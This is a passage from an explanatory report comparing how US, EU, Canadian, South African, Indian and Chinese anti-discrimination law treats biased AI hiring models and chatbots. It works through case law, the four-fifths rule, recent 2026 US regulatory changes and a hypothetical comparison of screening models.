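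The table covers the main national laws, with an emphasis on employment. For the EU, it covers the directives, which member states must write into their own law. States, provinces and EU members often have stricter rules.

| | Protected characteristics | Effects without intent | What justifies a disparity | Measures favouring disadvantaged groups | Private companies and AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
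| United States | Race, colour, religion, sex, national origin; age and disability under separate laws | Unlawful in employment | Job-relatedness and business necessity, unless the employer refuses a less discriminatory alternative | Narrow room; no group-adjusted test scores | Binds employers; a claim against one developer is in court |
| European Union | Sex and ethnic origin at work and in services; religion, disability, age and sexual orientation at work | Unlawful | A legitimate aim and means that are appropriate and necessary | Allowed, but no automatic preference | Binds employers and many services; developers mainly through the AI Act |
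| Canada | A long list that varies by province | Unlawful | Reasonable necessity, including accommodation up to undue hardship | Allowed | Binds employers and services; developers largely untested |
| India | Religion, race, caste, sex and place of birth in the constitution | Unlawful for the state | A legitimate purpose and a proportionate burden | Extensive reservations in public jobs and education | Binds private employers only through scattered statutes |
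| South Africa | A long, open list, including language and culture | Unlawful if unfair | Fairness, judged mainly by the effect on the people concerned | Allowed, and compulsory for larger employers | Binds private employers and services; developers largely untested |
| China | Ethnicity, race, sex and religion at work; AI rules add region, occupation and others | Unsettled | No general test | Allowed, with a disability employment quota | Binds employers, and binds public AI services directly |

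Developers seldom set out to treat groups differently, so most residual biases are unintended effects. All the countries compared here except China clearly recognise that such effects can be unlawful, but they differ on what excuses them and who has to prove it.

### Griggs and the American three-step test

American law on disparate impact starts with the Supreme Court's *Griggs v. Duke Power Company* (1971). Duke Power, an electricity company in North Carolina, required a high-school diploma or a passing score on an intelligence test for jobs it had previously given only to white workers. In the 1960 census, 12% of Black men and 34% of white men in the state had finished high school, a ratio of 0.35, almost the same as model Y's.

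The Supreme Court ruled against Duke Power even though the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate and the company paid two-thirds of the tuition for employees who went back to school. Good intentions do not make a requirement lawful if it excludes Black applicants at a much higher rate and has no proven connection to the work. A vice president had testified that the company thought its requirements would improve the workforce, but employees who had never met them were doing the jobs well. The Court also said that Congress had not told employers to prefer less qualified people, but that a test must measure "the person for the job, and not the person in the abstract". An employer that uses an AI screener trained to find people who resemble its current staff repeats Duke Power's mistake unless somebody has shown that the resemblance predicts good work.

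In 1991 Congress wrote a version of this doctrine into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law on employment discrimination. The text in the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare* has three steps:

1. The claimant shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.
2. The employer shows that the practice is job-related for the position and consistent with business necessity.
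3. If the employer succeeds, the claimant can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative exists and that the employer refuses to adopt it.

A claimant normally has to identify the specific practice that causes the harm. But if nobody can separate the elements of a decision process, the court may treat the whole process as one practice. This exception suits neural networks, whose inputs are hard to disentangle.

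The order of the steps also lets the law avoid the mathematical conflict between fairness measures, because the test doesn't require equal selection rates, equal error rates and calibration all at once. If selection rates differ, the employer only has to explain the gap, and evidence of accuracy can be an adequate explanation. But an employer who measures accuracy against managers' prejudiced ratings will appear to have a good defence even though the evidence is flawed.

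### The four-fifths rule

Title VII doesn't specify how large a gap must be to count as disparate impact. Since 1978, federal agencies have used the four-fifths rule from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under the regulations of the EEOC (2024), which enforces Title VII, a selection ratio below 0.8 is generally evidence of disparate impact. The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) discusses how adverse impact law may apply to selection tools that use AI.

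A gap small enough to satisfy the rule can still count as disparate impact if it is significant both statistically and in practice, or if the employer discouraged a group from applying. A larger gap may not count if it is based on very few people. For example, if an employer hires three of five men and two of five women, the ratio is 0.67, but hiring one more woman would close the gap. An employer that keeps no records can also face an inference of disparate impact if a group is under-represented in its workforce.

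The four-fifths rule may not last much longer. In July 2026, National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reported that the EEOC planned to rescind the Guidelines. Final action was projected for November 2026, to take effect in January 2027, though such dates often slip. Rescission would remove the agencies' usual benchmark and the accepted methods of proving that a test is job-related, but the three-step test would remain because it is in the statute. The federal government also disputes how far disparate impact liability can constitutionally go, while fourteen state attorneys general insist in *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections* that it remains enforceable. A developer therefore can't stop measuring selection ratios just because the four-fifths rule ends.

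Title VII gives employers little freedom to correct a gap between groups by favouring one of them. It does not require employers to use preferences to fix an unbalanced workforce, and it forbids them from adjusting test scores or setting different cut-offs by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. A deployer therefore can't equalise selection rates by giving one of these groups a lower pass mark. Two Supreme Court rulings, *Weber* (1979) and *Johnson* (1987), allow some voluntary affirmative action. The EEOC withdrew its guidance on such action in June 2026, but J. J. Keller's *EEOC rescinds guidance on voluntary affirmative action plans* (2026) notes that this did not reverse those rulings.

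### Direct and indirect discrimination in the EU

In the EU, the excuses available to an employer depend on whether the discrimination is direct or indirect. Paternolli, Dalla Preda and Giacobazzi explain in *Fairness of AI Systems in the Legal Context* that indirect discrimination is lawful only if the neutral rule behind it serves a legitimate aim by means that are "appropriate and necessary".

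Direct discrimination has no such general defence. The directives allow a short list of exceptions, such as for a job that only a person of a particular sex can do, and a wider one for age. The law is stricter here because direct discrimination bases the decision on the characteristic itself, which is what the directives are meant to stop. A neutral rule may have a good purpose unrelated to the group it harms, which a court can weigh against that harm. In *Dekker* (1990), a Dutch employer turned down a pregnant applicant because its insurer would not cover her maternity absence. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that this was direct sex discrimination, since only women can be refused a job for being pregnant, and that the cost did not justify it.

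*Dekker* matters for AI because pregnancy was a proxy for sex, and a model can find such proxies by itself. In *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (2023), Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth argue that lawyers too readily classify algorithmic bias as indirect. They argue that if a model relies on a feature that only members of one group have, the discrimination may be direct even if nobody intended it. The employer would then lose the defence that its model is accurate. The argument doesn't apply to most features, though, because they correlate only loosely with a group.

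EU law also does not accept accurate statistics as an excuse for basing insurance premiums on sex. Insurers used to charge young men more than young women for car insurance because young men have more accidents. A 2004 directive banned premiums based on sex but let member states exempt insurers whose figures were relevant and accurate. Test-Achats, a Belgian consumer association, challenged the exemption, and in 2011 the Court of Justice struck it down, with effect from December 2012.

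The Court reasoned that the directive treated men and women as being in comparable situations, so an exemption with no end date contradicted the directive's purpose. It did not say that the figures were wrong or rule that statistics can never matter. Still, insurers had to give up a form of calibration. Premiums set separately for each sex match each sex's average risk, while a single premium overcharges one sex and undercharges the other unless other information makes up the difference.

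The European Commission later advised insurers that they could keep using factors that correlate with sex if those factors affect risk in their own right. For example, engine size is acceptable even if men tend to drive more powerful cars. So some differences in what men and women pay can remain, even though the ruling stopped insurers from using sex itself to calculate premiums.

American employers have been under a similar restriction since 1978. In *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart*, a public employer made women pay more into their pensions because women live longer on average. The Supreme Court accepted that difference but ruled for the women, because Title VII protects individuals and many women die earlier than the average man. The ruling covers employers, not insurers in general, and many states still let car insurers use sex to set premiums.

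Protection in the EU also depends on the characteristic and the activity. The directives forbid ethnic discrimination in employment, education and services, but they cover religion, disability, age and sexual orientation only at work, leaving the rest to national law. Protection is weak for combined characteristics too. Paternolli and colleagues list intersectional discrimination as a separate category, but in *Parris* (2016) the Court of Justice refused to find discrimination on two grounds together when neither was established separately. A model that treats Muslim women badly, but not Muslims or women as a whole, might therefore not break EU law.

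Employers in the EU may take positive action within limits. The Court of Justice rejected an automatic preference for equally qualified women in *Kalanke* (1995). It accepted a similar preference in *Marschall* (1997) because that rule left room to consider each man's circumstances. The Court does not allow an employer to prefer a clearly less qualified candidate.

### Models Y and Z in court

Suppose that groups A and B are ethnic groups and that an employer uses model Y. An American court would first ask whether the gap is large enough to need explaining, and it is under either model. The selection ratios, 0.36 for Y and 0.5 for Z, are far below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8, and both gaps are more than 11 standard errors, while courts usually look for two or three. But this doesn't prove that the models are badly made. A perfect model would select all 500 suitable people in group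 A and all 200 in group B, and its ratio of 0.4 would also fail the four-fifths rule. To reach 0.8 without selecting fewer people from group A, an employer would have to select 400 from group B, at least half of them unsuitable.

The court would then ask how anyone knows who is suitable. The Guidelines call for data showing that a selection procedure predicts important elements of job performance. Records of completed work would support the employer's case, while a finding that Y merely imitates past hiring decisions would weaken it. In *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel interprets business necessity much more loosely, as requiring only that a practice rationally serve a valid business purpose. Y would easily meet that standard. The opinion guides the executive branch but doesn't bind the courts.

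If Y passes, the dispute turns to Z, which has the smaller gap but selects 50 more unsuitable people. Under the Guidelines, employers should use the less discriminatory of two procedures that are "substantially equally valid", and a claimant could argue that accuracies of 83.5% and 85% are close enough. The Office of Legal Counsel requires an alternative to be equally effective, including in cost, and Z would probably fail that standard.

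Title VII does not settle whether an alternative practice must be "equally effective". It defines an alternative practice by the law as it stood on 4 June 1989, the day before the Supreme Court used that phrase in *Wards Cove v. Atonio*. However, the Court was quoting an opinion from the year before, so both sides have an argument.

Much would depend on what "selected" means. If it means an interview, Z leads to 50 wasted interviews and a claimant has a respectable case. If it means a job, Z leads to 50 bad hires and the claimant will probably lose. The Guidelines also treat a different use of the same test as an alternative, so the claimant might propose a lower cut-off for everyone, followed by interviews. An employer using X would be in a much weaker position, because it could switch to Y without losing accuracy.

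A European court would consider many of the same questions but place the burden differently. EU law has no four-fifths rule. The Court of Justice has asked whether a "considerably smaller" share of one group meets a requirement. In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), 68.9% of women and 77.4% of men met it, a ratio of 0.89, and the court doubted that this gap was large enough. The gaps under Y and Z are much larger, so the employer would have to justify either.

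The court would ask what the employer is trying to achieve, whether Y actually identifies suitable people, and whether something less harmful would work. The last question brings in Z, where the employer has to show that Y is necessary. In the EU, unlike in the United States, an employer that never looked for an alternative risks losing on this point once the claimant has established a presumption of discrimination.

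Two other rulings make secrecy legally risky for a European employer. In *Danfoss* (1989), the Court of Justice held that an employer with an opaque pay system must prove that it does not discriminate once a worker shows that women earn less on average. In *Meister* (2012), it held that refusing a rejected applicant all information can count as evidence of discrimination, even though the applicant has no right to it. Under *Hill and Stapleton* (1998), the employer also can't defend Y solely because avoiding the disparity would cost more, but it could argue that 50 unsuitable employees would damage the work. On these figures, Y is easier to defend in the United States than in the EU, and a documented comparison with Z would help in both.

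### Canada's duty to accommodate

In Canada the employer must also consider whether it could have treated the excluded person differently. The leading case, usually called *Meiorin* (1999), concerned Tawney Meiorin, who had fought forest fires in British Columbia for three years when the government introduced fitness tests. She took 49 seconds too long to run 2.5 kilometres and lost her job. About 35% of women passed the tests at the first attempt, compared with 65% to 70% of men, a ratio close to model Z's.

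The Supreme Court of Canada ruled for her and replaced the separate rules on direct and indirect discrimination with one test. The employer must show that it adopted the standard for a purpose connected to the job, that it honestly believed the standard was necessary, and that the standard is reasonably necessary. To prove the last point, it must show that it could not accommodate people like the claimant without undue hardship, which means more than some cost and inconvenience.

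Under this test, evidence that Y is accurate on average would not be enough. Y rejects 60 of the 200 suitable people in group B. If it does so because it misreads foreign qualifications, the employer may have to offer those applicants another way to show they are suitable, such as a work sample. This would reduce the harm without changing the model, but people who only compare selection ratios can easily miss this option.

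Canadian law has been more permissive than EU law about using accurate statistics. In *Zurich Insurance* (1992), a young single man in Ontario complained that he paid more for car insurance because of his age, sex and marital status. The Supreme Court upheld the premium because the insurer had no practical alternative at the time, but it warned the industry to look for one. An insurer whose model prices by sex could therefore have a defence in Ontario that it has not had in the EU since 2012.

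Canada's constitutional right to equality binds only governments. Private companies must follow human rights statutes, a federal one for industries such as banking and airlines and provincial ones for most others. These statutes generally permit special programmes for disadvantaged groups. A federal bill that would have imposed specific duties concerning biased output from high-impact AI systems lapsed in January 2025, when Parliament was prorogued.

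### South Africa's test of unfairness

South Africa's constitution prohibits "unfair discrimination", so a court can find that someone discriminated and still uphold the discrimination as fair. The listed grounds include race, sex, pregnancy, sexual orientation, disability, culture, language and birth, and courts can add others that affect human dignity in a comparable way. Courts presume that discrimination on a listed ground is unfair.

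Under *Harksen v. Lane* (1997), a court deciding fairness considers the affected people's position in society, whether they suffered discrimination in the past, the purpose of the measure, and how badly it harms their rights and dignity. The same statistical gap can therefore be fair or unfair depending on whom it disadvantages.

After apartheid, the city of Pretoria charged formerly white suburbs by meter for water and electricity, while formerly Black townships, which had few meters, paid a flat rate. When residents fell behind on payments, the city sued only those in the suburbs. A suburban resident challenged this treatment, and in *City Council of Pretoria v. Walker* (1998), South Africa's Constitutional Court treated the distinction between areas as indirect race discrimination. It held that the flat rate was fair as a temporary measure but that the selective lawsuits were unfair, even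 though the complainant belonged to a historically privileged group.

South Africa's Employment Equity Act covers private employers. If an applicant alleges discrimination on a listed ground, the employer must prove that it did not happen, that it was rational and not unfair, or that it was otherwise justifiable. The Act also bans psychological tests and "similar assessments" unless they are scientifically valid, can be applied fairly and are not biased against any group. It is uncertain whether a résumé screener counts as a similar assessment. If it does, a developer that knows screener Y misses 30% of suitable people in group B but only 20% in group A would struggle to call it unbiased.

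South African law requires employers with at least 50 staff to take affirmative action. They must work towards a workforce in which Black people, women and people with disabilities are equitably represented, using numerical goals but not rigid quotas. American law permits at most a small part of this.

### Caste and the reach of Indian law

India's constitution forbids the state to discriminate on grounds of religion, race, caste, sex or place of birth, and it abolishes untouchability. It also allows reservations, which set aside public jobs and university places for particular groups. In central government recruitment by open competition, the reserved shares are 15% for Scheduled Castes (the official category for Dalits), 7.5% for Scheduled Tribes, 27% for Other Backward Classes and 10% for poorer people outside those categories.

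A hiring model for a public employer in India may have to take caste category into account, because reserved posts can have their own merit lists and cut-offs. A developer that removed caste from the model to make it neutral would make it useless for filling those posts. In the United States, Title VII bans employers from setting separate cut-offs by race.

Indian courts have also accepted that a policy's effects can matter without intent. In *Nitisha v. Union of India* (2021), women army officers had won the right to seek permanent commissions, but the army held them to medical standards that their male colleagues had met at a much younger age. It also used old performance reports, written when the women had no prospect of a permanent career. The Supreme Court found indirect discrimination, drawing on *Griggs* and a Canadian test from 2020.

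However, *Nitisha* concerned the state, and India has no general law against discrimination by private employers. Reservations do not ordinarily extend to private firms, and when Haryana tried to reserve 75% of lower-paid private jobs for local residents, a High Court struck the law down in 2023. Separate statutes restrict private employers on sex, disability and transgender status, and one constitutional clause bars caste discrimination in access to shops, restaurants and hotels. Another law punishes specified abuses against Dalits, such as public humiliation, whoever commits them. None of these clearly covers a private employer whose model rejects more Dalits because it scores rural colleges too low.

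India's constitution addresses caste more directly than any other in the table, but private companies there may face weaker legal limits on caste bias in hiring than on sex bias. India's AI governance guidelines of November 2025 do not change this, since they are voluntary and rely on existing law. A developer who treats any lawful model as acceptable would therefore have little reason to test for caste bias, even though caste is one of the characteristics on which models have performed worst.

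### China's rules for generative AI

Of the laws compared here, China's regulate chatbot bias most directly. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023, require providers to take effective measures against discrimination based on ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, sex, age, occupation and health. The duty applies when providers design algorithms, choose training data, build and improve models, and provide the service.

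The Measures don't define "discrimination" or "effective measures", and they contain no test for when discrimination is justified. They apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, including those provided from abroad, but not to tools that a company develops and uses internally. They would cover a public chatbot that mocked people from Henan province, but probably not Model Y, which is an employer's private screening tool.

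In a February 2024 technical document, China's cybersecurity standards committee told providers to have people check answers to at least 1,000 test questions covering its list of risks, which includes discrimination, and set a minimum pass rate of 90%. This is a rare official figure for how much bad output a provider may tolerate. But the pass rate combines discrimination with politically forbidden content and other risks, so a model could pass even if most of its failures affected one group. Checking answers one at a time also can't reveal that a model always portrays nurses as women.

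Chinese employment law separately forbids discrimination by ethnicity, race, sex and religious belief, and rejected applicants can sue. Courts have also ruled against discrimination on other grounds. In 2019 the Hangzhou Internet Court awarded 10,000 yuan to a woman a resort had rejected because she came from Henan. This was direct discrimination, and the company had recorded the reason. Chinese statutes do not define indirect discrimination, so it is uncertain how a court would treat an unexplained gap like Y's. Employers must also fill a share of posts, at least 1.5% nationally, with people with disabilities or pay a levy.

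### Who answers for a developer's model

Apart from China's rules, most of these laws were written for employers, landlords and shops, so a developer might expect its customers to face the claims. Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) advises American employers that plaintiffs will generally sue them rather than the vendor. However, one prominent case was brought against a vendor.

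Derek Mobley and other rejected applicants are suing Workday, a California company whose software screens candidates for many employers. In 2024 a federal court held that Workday could be liable under federal discrimination law as the employers' agent, as Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers’ Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024) explains. According to Epstein Becker Green's *California District Court Rules That Software Vendor Is Subject to Title VII*, the court reasoned that covering people who make decisions but exempting software that makes them could severely weaken the law.

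A further ruling in June 2026 matters more for a model used worldwide. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood) reports that the judge let claims under California law proceed because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its headquarters there. Workday could be directly liable for its own conduct, whether or not its customers are. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that the judge rejected Workday's argument that the state's law doesn't cover screening people outside California for jobs in other states and countries.

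These rulings only allow the claims to continue, and no court has found that the software discriminates. But if the reasoning holds, a California developer may owe duties under California law to applicants on other continents. Title VII is narrower because it does not cover the foreign operations of foreign employers that no American company controls.

Workday supplies a finished screening tool. A company that supplies a general-purpose language model, which a customer then turns into a screener, is further from the hiring decision and has a better argument that it is not an employer's agent. In the EU, such a company would more often face the AI Act, which regulates developers as well as deployers, than an ordinary discrimination claim.

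### Unlawful nearly everywhere, or only in some places

All six legal systems forbid employers, public or private, to reject an applicant simply for being a woman, with narrow exceptions for particular jobs. Nearly all also forbid rejecting people for their ethnicity or religion, though private employment in India is the main gap. If a model openly rejects applicants on any of these grounds, its developer only has to decide whether an exception applies.

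Countries differ more in how their laws treat unequal decisions that come from a neutral model. A private employer using such a model would need to justify it in the United States, the EU, Canada and South Africa. It might not need to in India, and whether it would in China is unclear. The groups protected by law also vary. India's constitution names caste, while elsewhere a claimant usually has to argue that caste is covered by ancestry, ethnicity or religion, although Seattle banned caste discrimination by name in 2023. China's AI rules list regional origin, and South Africa's constitution lists language. The United States, the EU, Canada and South Africa protect workers from discrimination based on sexual orientation, but Chinese employment law does not list it.

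It is often lawful for a product to serve some groups worse than others. A private company's dictation app that misunderstands a regional accent would probably break no American federal law, because federal law on private services deals mostly with intentional discrimination. In the EU, a claimant could argue that the accent is tied to ethnic origin and demand a justification. A speaker of Romani-accented Hungarian could make that argument more easily than a Glaswegian. The claim is more straightforward in South Africa, where the law lists language as a ground of discrimination and covers private services.

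Laws address stereotypes and skewed portrayal the least. Hate speech and harassment laws cover extreme cases in most of these countries, but discrimination law usually requires that someone be refused a job or a service, which rarely happens when a story generator makes its Jewish characters financiers. China's Measures could cover that kind of stereotyping. It is doubtful that they cover a generator that leaves Dalits out of its stories about Indian weddings, because the listed grounds do not include caste and no individual story is discriminatory.

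## When one authority requires a correction that another forbids

The most direct way to reduce a gap between groups may be unlawful. An employer using model Y could narrow the gap by giving group B a lower pass mark, but that would mean judging applicants by their group. Both American and EU law restrict such disparate treatment more tightly than disparate impact.

Title VII prohibits both disparate treatment and disparate impact, and American courts have had to reconcile the two prohibitions for decades. Since 2025 the federal government has argued that the ban on disparate treatment should nearly always prevail. The EU, meanwhile, requires developers of hiring software to look for bias and reduce it. A developer that sells one model in both markets may therefore have to make a correction in Europe that could get its customers sued in the United States.

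### Ricci v. DeStefano

In 2003, 118 firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut, sat exams for promotion to lieutenant or captain. On the lieutenant's exam, 58% of white candidates passed, compared with 32% of Black candidates and 20% of Hispanic candidates. The Black and Hispanic pass rates were 0.54 and 0.34 of the white rate, well below the four-fifths guideline for disparate impact. The city had eight vacancies for lieutenant, and its rules limited the choice to the ten highest scorers, who were all white. Fearing a disparate impact suit, the city threw out the results and promoted nobody. Seventeen white firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter then sued for disparate treatment, and in 2009 the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 in their favor.

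The city had marked everyone's exam the same way, but the Court held that the city rejected the results because of the race of the people who did well. It ruled that an employer may do this only with a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise lose a disparate impact case. A large gap in results between racial groups was not enough, and the Court found no strong evidence that the exams were unrelated to the job or that the city had refused an equally valid alternative.

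A Black firefighter, Michael Briscoe, later sued over the same exam, arguing that it gave the written part too much weight. In 2011 a federal appeals court let his disparate impact claim go ahead, so the city had to defend itself against lawsuits from both sides.

*Ricci* leaves an employer more freedom before it gives a test than after. The Court said that Title VII does not stop an employer from considering beforehand how to design a test so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. This favours a developer that compares models before release over an employer that switches models after seeing whom the first one selected. The Court did not explain how far a designer may go in choosing a test for its expected racial results, or decide whether the Constitution allows race-conscious corrections even when the evidence is strong.

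### Corrections from most to least exposed

| Correction | In the hiring example | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different cut-offs by group | Lower the pass mark for group B | Title VII bans it for race, colour, religion, sex and national origin | Direct discrimination unless it qualifies as positive action |
| Rejecting results after seeing them by group | Discard Y's selections because too few are from group B | Unlawful without the strong evidence *Ricci* demands | Risky if people lose places because of their group |
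| Group-aware training | Give suitable people in group B more weight in the training data | Unsettled | Probably lawful, within limits on sensitive data |
| Choosing among models that never see the group | Replace Y with Z | Safer, but the motive may matter | May be needed to justify the employer's practice |
| Correcting the target or the data | Relabel suitable people whom managers wrongly marked unsuitable | Low risk | Low risk, and often expected |

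Group-aware training is the hardest of these to classify. In one common method, reweighing, the developer weights the training examples so that suitable people make up the same share of each group. In the hiring example, 35% of all applicants are suitable, so the developer would weight each group to reach 35%. Each suitable person would count as 1.75 people in group B and 0.7 in group A, and each unsuitable person as about 0.81 in group B and 1.3 in group A.

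The finished model does not take an applicant's group as an input, so it gives two people with identical applications the same score, and a developer would rely on that to defend the method. A rejected applicant from group A would point to the training weights, which differ by group and exist only to change the groups' results. The Supreme Court has not decided which argument wins, but it held in *Ames* (2025) that people from majority groups can bring disparate treatment claims under Title VII on the same terms as anyone else.

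The legal risk of choosing between group-blind models depends on the employer's reason. An employer that replaces X with Y can point to higher accuracy. Replacing Y with Z lowers accuracy by 1.5 points, so a claimant could argue that race explains the change. However, Z misses 140 of the 700 suitable applicants and Y misses 160, so an employer that is more worried about losing good candidates than about wasted interviews has a reason unrelated to group to prefer Z. Title VII also penalises employers for refusing less discriminatory alternatives, so it would be odd if merely looking for one were illegal.

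### Colorado's two laws

The federal retreat began in April 2025, when President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate impact enforcement low priority (Executive Order 14281). The order, as the Justice Department quotes it, says the doctrine creates a "near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination wherever outcomes differ. That overstates the law, since an employer can answer the presumption by showing its practice is job-related. The EEOC nevertheless told its staff to close pending disparate impact charges by the end of September 2025.

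By contrast, Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205, passed in 2024, would have required companies to use reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination", including unintended disparate impact. Companies deploying high-risk systems would also have had to run risk-management programmes and assess their systems' effects, as Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* explains.

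Elon Musk's company xAI sued on 9 April 2026 to block Colorado's law. According to CFO Dive, the company argued that the term "algorithmic discrimination" was unconstitutionally vague. Later that month the Justice Department (2026) moved to join the suit. Citing the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, it objected that Colorado was making companies prevent unintended disparities by race and sex while exempting discrimination meant to advance diversity or redress past wrongs.

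The objection to the exemption is stronger, because the exemption openly allowed companies to treat people differently by group for purposes the state approved of. The objection to the duty would also count against Title VII, because Title VII covers unintended effects too.

The suit produced no final ruling on either point. A federal court blocked enforcement on 27 April while the litigation continued (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). On 14 May the governor signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Robert Rodriguez, the state senator who sponsored both laws, described himself as "maybe a little bit ahead of my time" with the first (CBS News, *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*).

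The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, as DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) points out. It instead requires developers to tell deployers about a system's intended uses, training data, and known limitations and risks. Deployers must notify people that they use such a system. If a decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to explain the system's role. That person can then ask to correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, have a human reconsider the decision. Only the state attorney general can enforce these duties.

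But the law also confirms that developers and deployers can be liable under Colorado's existing anti-discrimination law, with fault divided between them. A developer is liable only for uses that it intended, advertised or otherwise provided for, and it generally can't use a contract to pass the cost of its own discrimination on to a customer. A company selling Y for hiring in Colorado would therefore have no special duty to reduce the gap. It would probably have to disclose that Y misses 30% of suitable people in group B, and an applicant could still sue it.

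The developer of a general-purpose chatbot can stay outside the new law more easily, because the law does not cover a chatbot that nobody markets or sets up for decisions such as hiring, as long as its usage policy forbids that use.

### The Office of Legal Counsel's three corrections

On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel told the EEOC that its approach to disparate impact was unconstitutional. The Office would keep the doctrine only to uncover practices that probably involve intentional discrimination, and it made three corrections to the EEOC's approach. First, it adopted the loose reading of business necessity that would protect Y, and would presume that ordinary requirements such as aptitude tests are job-related. Second, it required any alternative to be equally effective, which Z probably is not. Third, it required claimants to prove that the particular practice,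 not outside circumstances, caused the gap.

The requirement to prove causation could matter a great deal for AI. In the hiring example, even a perfect model would have a selection ratio of 0.4. An employer using Y, whose ratio is 0.36, could therefore argue that the applicants' qualifications cause nearly all of the gap. The claimant might then have to show that the base rates are wrong, for example because managers mislabelled suitable people.

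The Office mainly argues that fear of disparate impact suits pushes employers into making decisions by race, as New Haven did in *Ricci*. But New Haven lost, so the law already penalised the overreaction that worries the Office. *Griggs* is also a problem for this argument, because Duke Power lost even though the lower courts found that it had no intent to discriminate. The Office replies that this finding was doubtful, since the company had segregated its jobs and introduced a new test on the day Title VII took effect. Those facts do cast doubt on the finding, but the Supreme Court accepted it.

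The Office has better support in *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), a voting rights case in which the Supreme Court interpreted a ban on discriminatory results to apply only when the circumstances strongly suggest intent. If the Court interpreted Title VII the same way, most of the Office's position would become law. But none of the three steps in Title VII requires proof of intent.

The opinion does not address age discrimination, which falls under a separate statute and is part of the case against Workday. It also accepts that statistics can help prove intent, so an employer that keeps using a model after learning of a large, easily avoidable gap could face a claim even on the Office's view.

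### What federal agencies did next

Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026) warns that employers can no longer defend themselves by showing that they relied in good faith on the EEOC's guidelines on voluntary affirmative action, which the agency withdrew in June. In July the EEOC voted to propose ending the annual reports in which employers count their staff by race and sex, which it called "potentially unconstitutional", according to Bricker's *EEOC Votes To Rescind Data Reporting Requirements*. The law firm Seyfarth notes that employers must keep filing the reports until the EEOC issues a final rule.

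In August the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, also gave up disparate impact cases. It argued that such cases exceed its authority and effectively make companies base decisions on race, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*. By October the EEOC had sent its plan to rescind the Uniform Guidelines to the White House for review, Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports. Those guidelines are the source of the four-fifths rule. Later that month the EEOC withdrew its 2012 guidance on arrest and conviction records, but said employers could keep any lawful practices they had adopted because of that guidance.

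Neither these steps nor the Office of Legal Counsel's opinion changes Title VII. A rejected applicant can still file a charge with the EEOC, wait for a notice of the right to sue, and bring a disparate impact case. But applicants can expect little federal help, and without an agency's investigators they may struggle to get evidence about a model that only the company can test.

### The replies

In September 2026 fourteen state attorneys general answered that neither the president nor federal agencies can rewrite a statute. They agree with the Office of Legal Counsel that disparate-impact liability helps to expose hidden intent, but they say it also removes unjustified barriers that nobody intended. They recommend collecting data to check whether practices are fair, although the EEOC wants to stop requiring employers to report such data. An employer in one of these states that stopped measuring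 gaps to satisfy the federal government could have no defence in its own state.

The law professors Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson reply to the Office of Legal Counsel in an essay whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026). They argue that disparate impact doctrine is in the statute's text and has never required workforces to match the population. They also object that the Office offers no evidence that the doctrine forces employers to discriminate. The Office can point to *Ricci*, but one city's mistake is weak evidence of how often employers behave this way. Kim and Johnson have the better argument about the present statute. Their claim that it fits easily with equal protection is less certain, because the Supreme Court deliberately left that question open in *Ricci*.

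### A Supreme Court case on group-blind corrections

A case from Montgomery County, Maryland, may show how safe group-blind corrections are from legal challenge. The Supreme Court agreed to hear it on 19 October 2026 (ABC News, *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions*, 2026). Four selective middle schools choose pupils by lottery from those who do well enough on standardised tests. Pupils need higher scores to qualify if they come from more affluent schools, where Asian American pupils are concentrated. A group of parents says the county designed the policy to admit more Black and Latino pupils at the expense of Asian American pupils, while the county calls it a "colorblind lottery".

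The lower courts dismissed the case because Asian Americans made up at least as large a share of those admitted as of those who applied. The Supreme Court will decide whether a group must show that it is under-represented in this way to challenge a facially neutral policy as intentional discrimination. Somin (2026), in *Supreme Court Will Hear Case on "Facially Neutral" Discrimination Against Asian Students*, argues that the lower courts' test would let governments target a minority as long as it remained well represented. He supports the parents, and his wife represented the plaintiffs in a similar case.

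In the hiring example, suppose a public employer switches from model Y to model Z in order to select more people from group B. Group A's share of those selected falls from 74% to 67%, which is still above its 50% share of applicants. Under the lower courts' test, group A would have no case. If the parents win, group A might get a trial about why the employer switched, even though neither model is given anyone's group.

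The case concerns a public body and the Constitution, so it will not directly settle what private employers may do under Title VII. It could still affect employment law, according to Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump*.

### Ideological neutrality in federal contracts

Federal purchasing rules also affect stereotypes and portrayal, which discrimination law mostly does not cover. In July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, which tells agencies to buy only large language models that follow two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". Under the neutrality principle, developers must not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order describes diversity, equity and inclusion as such an ideology and lists the "manipulation of racial or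 sexual representation in model outputs" as part of it.

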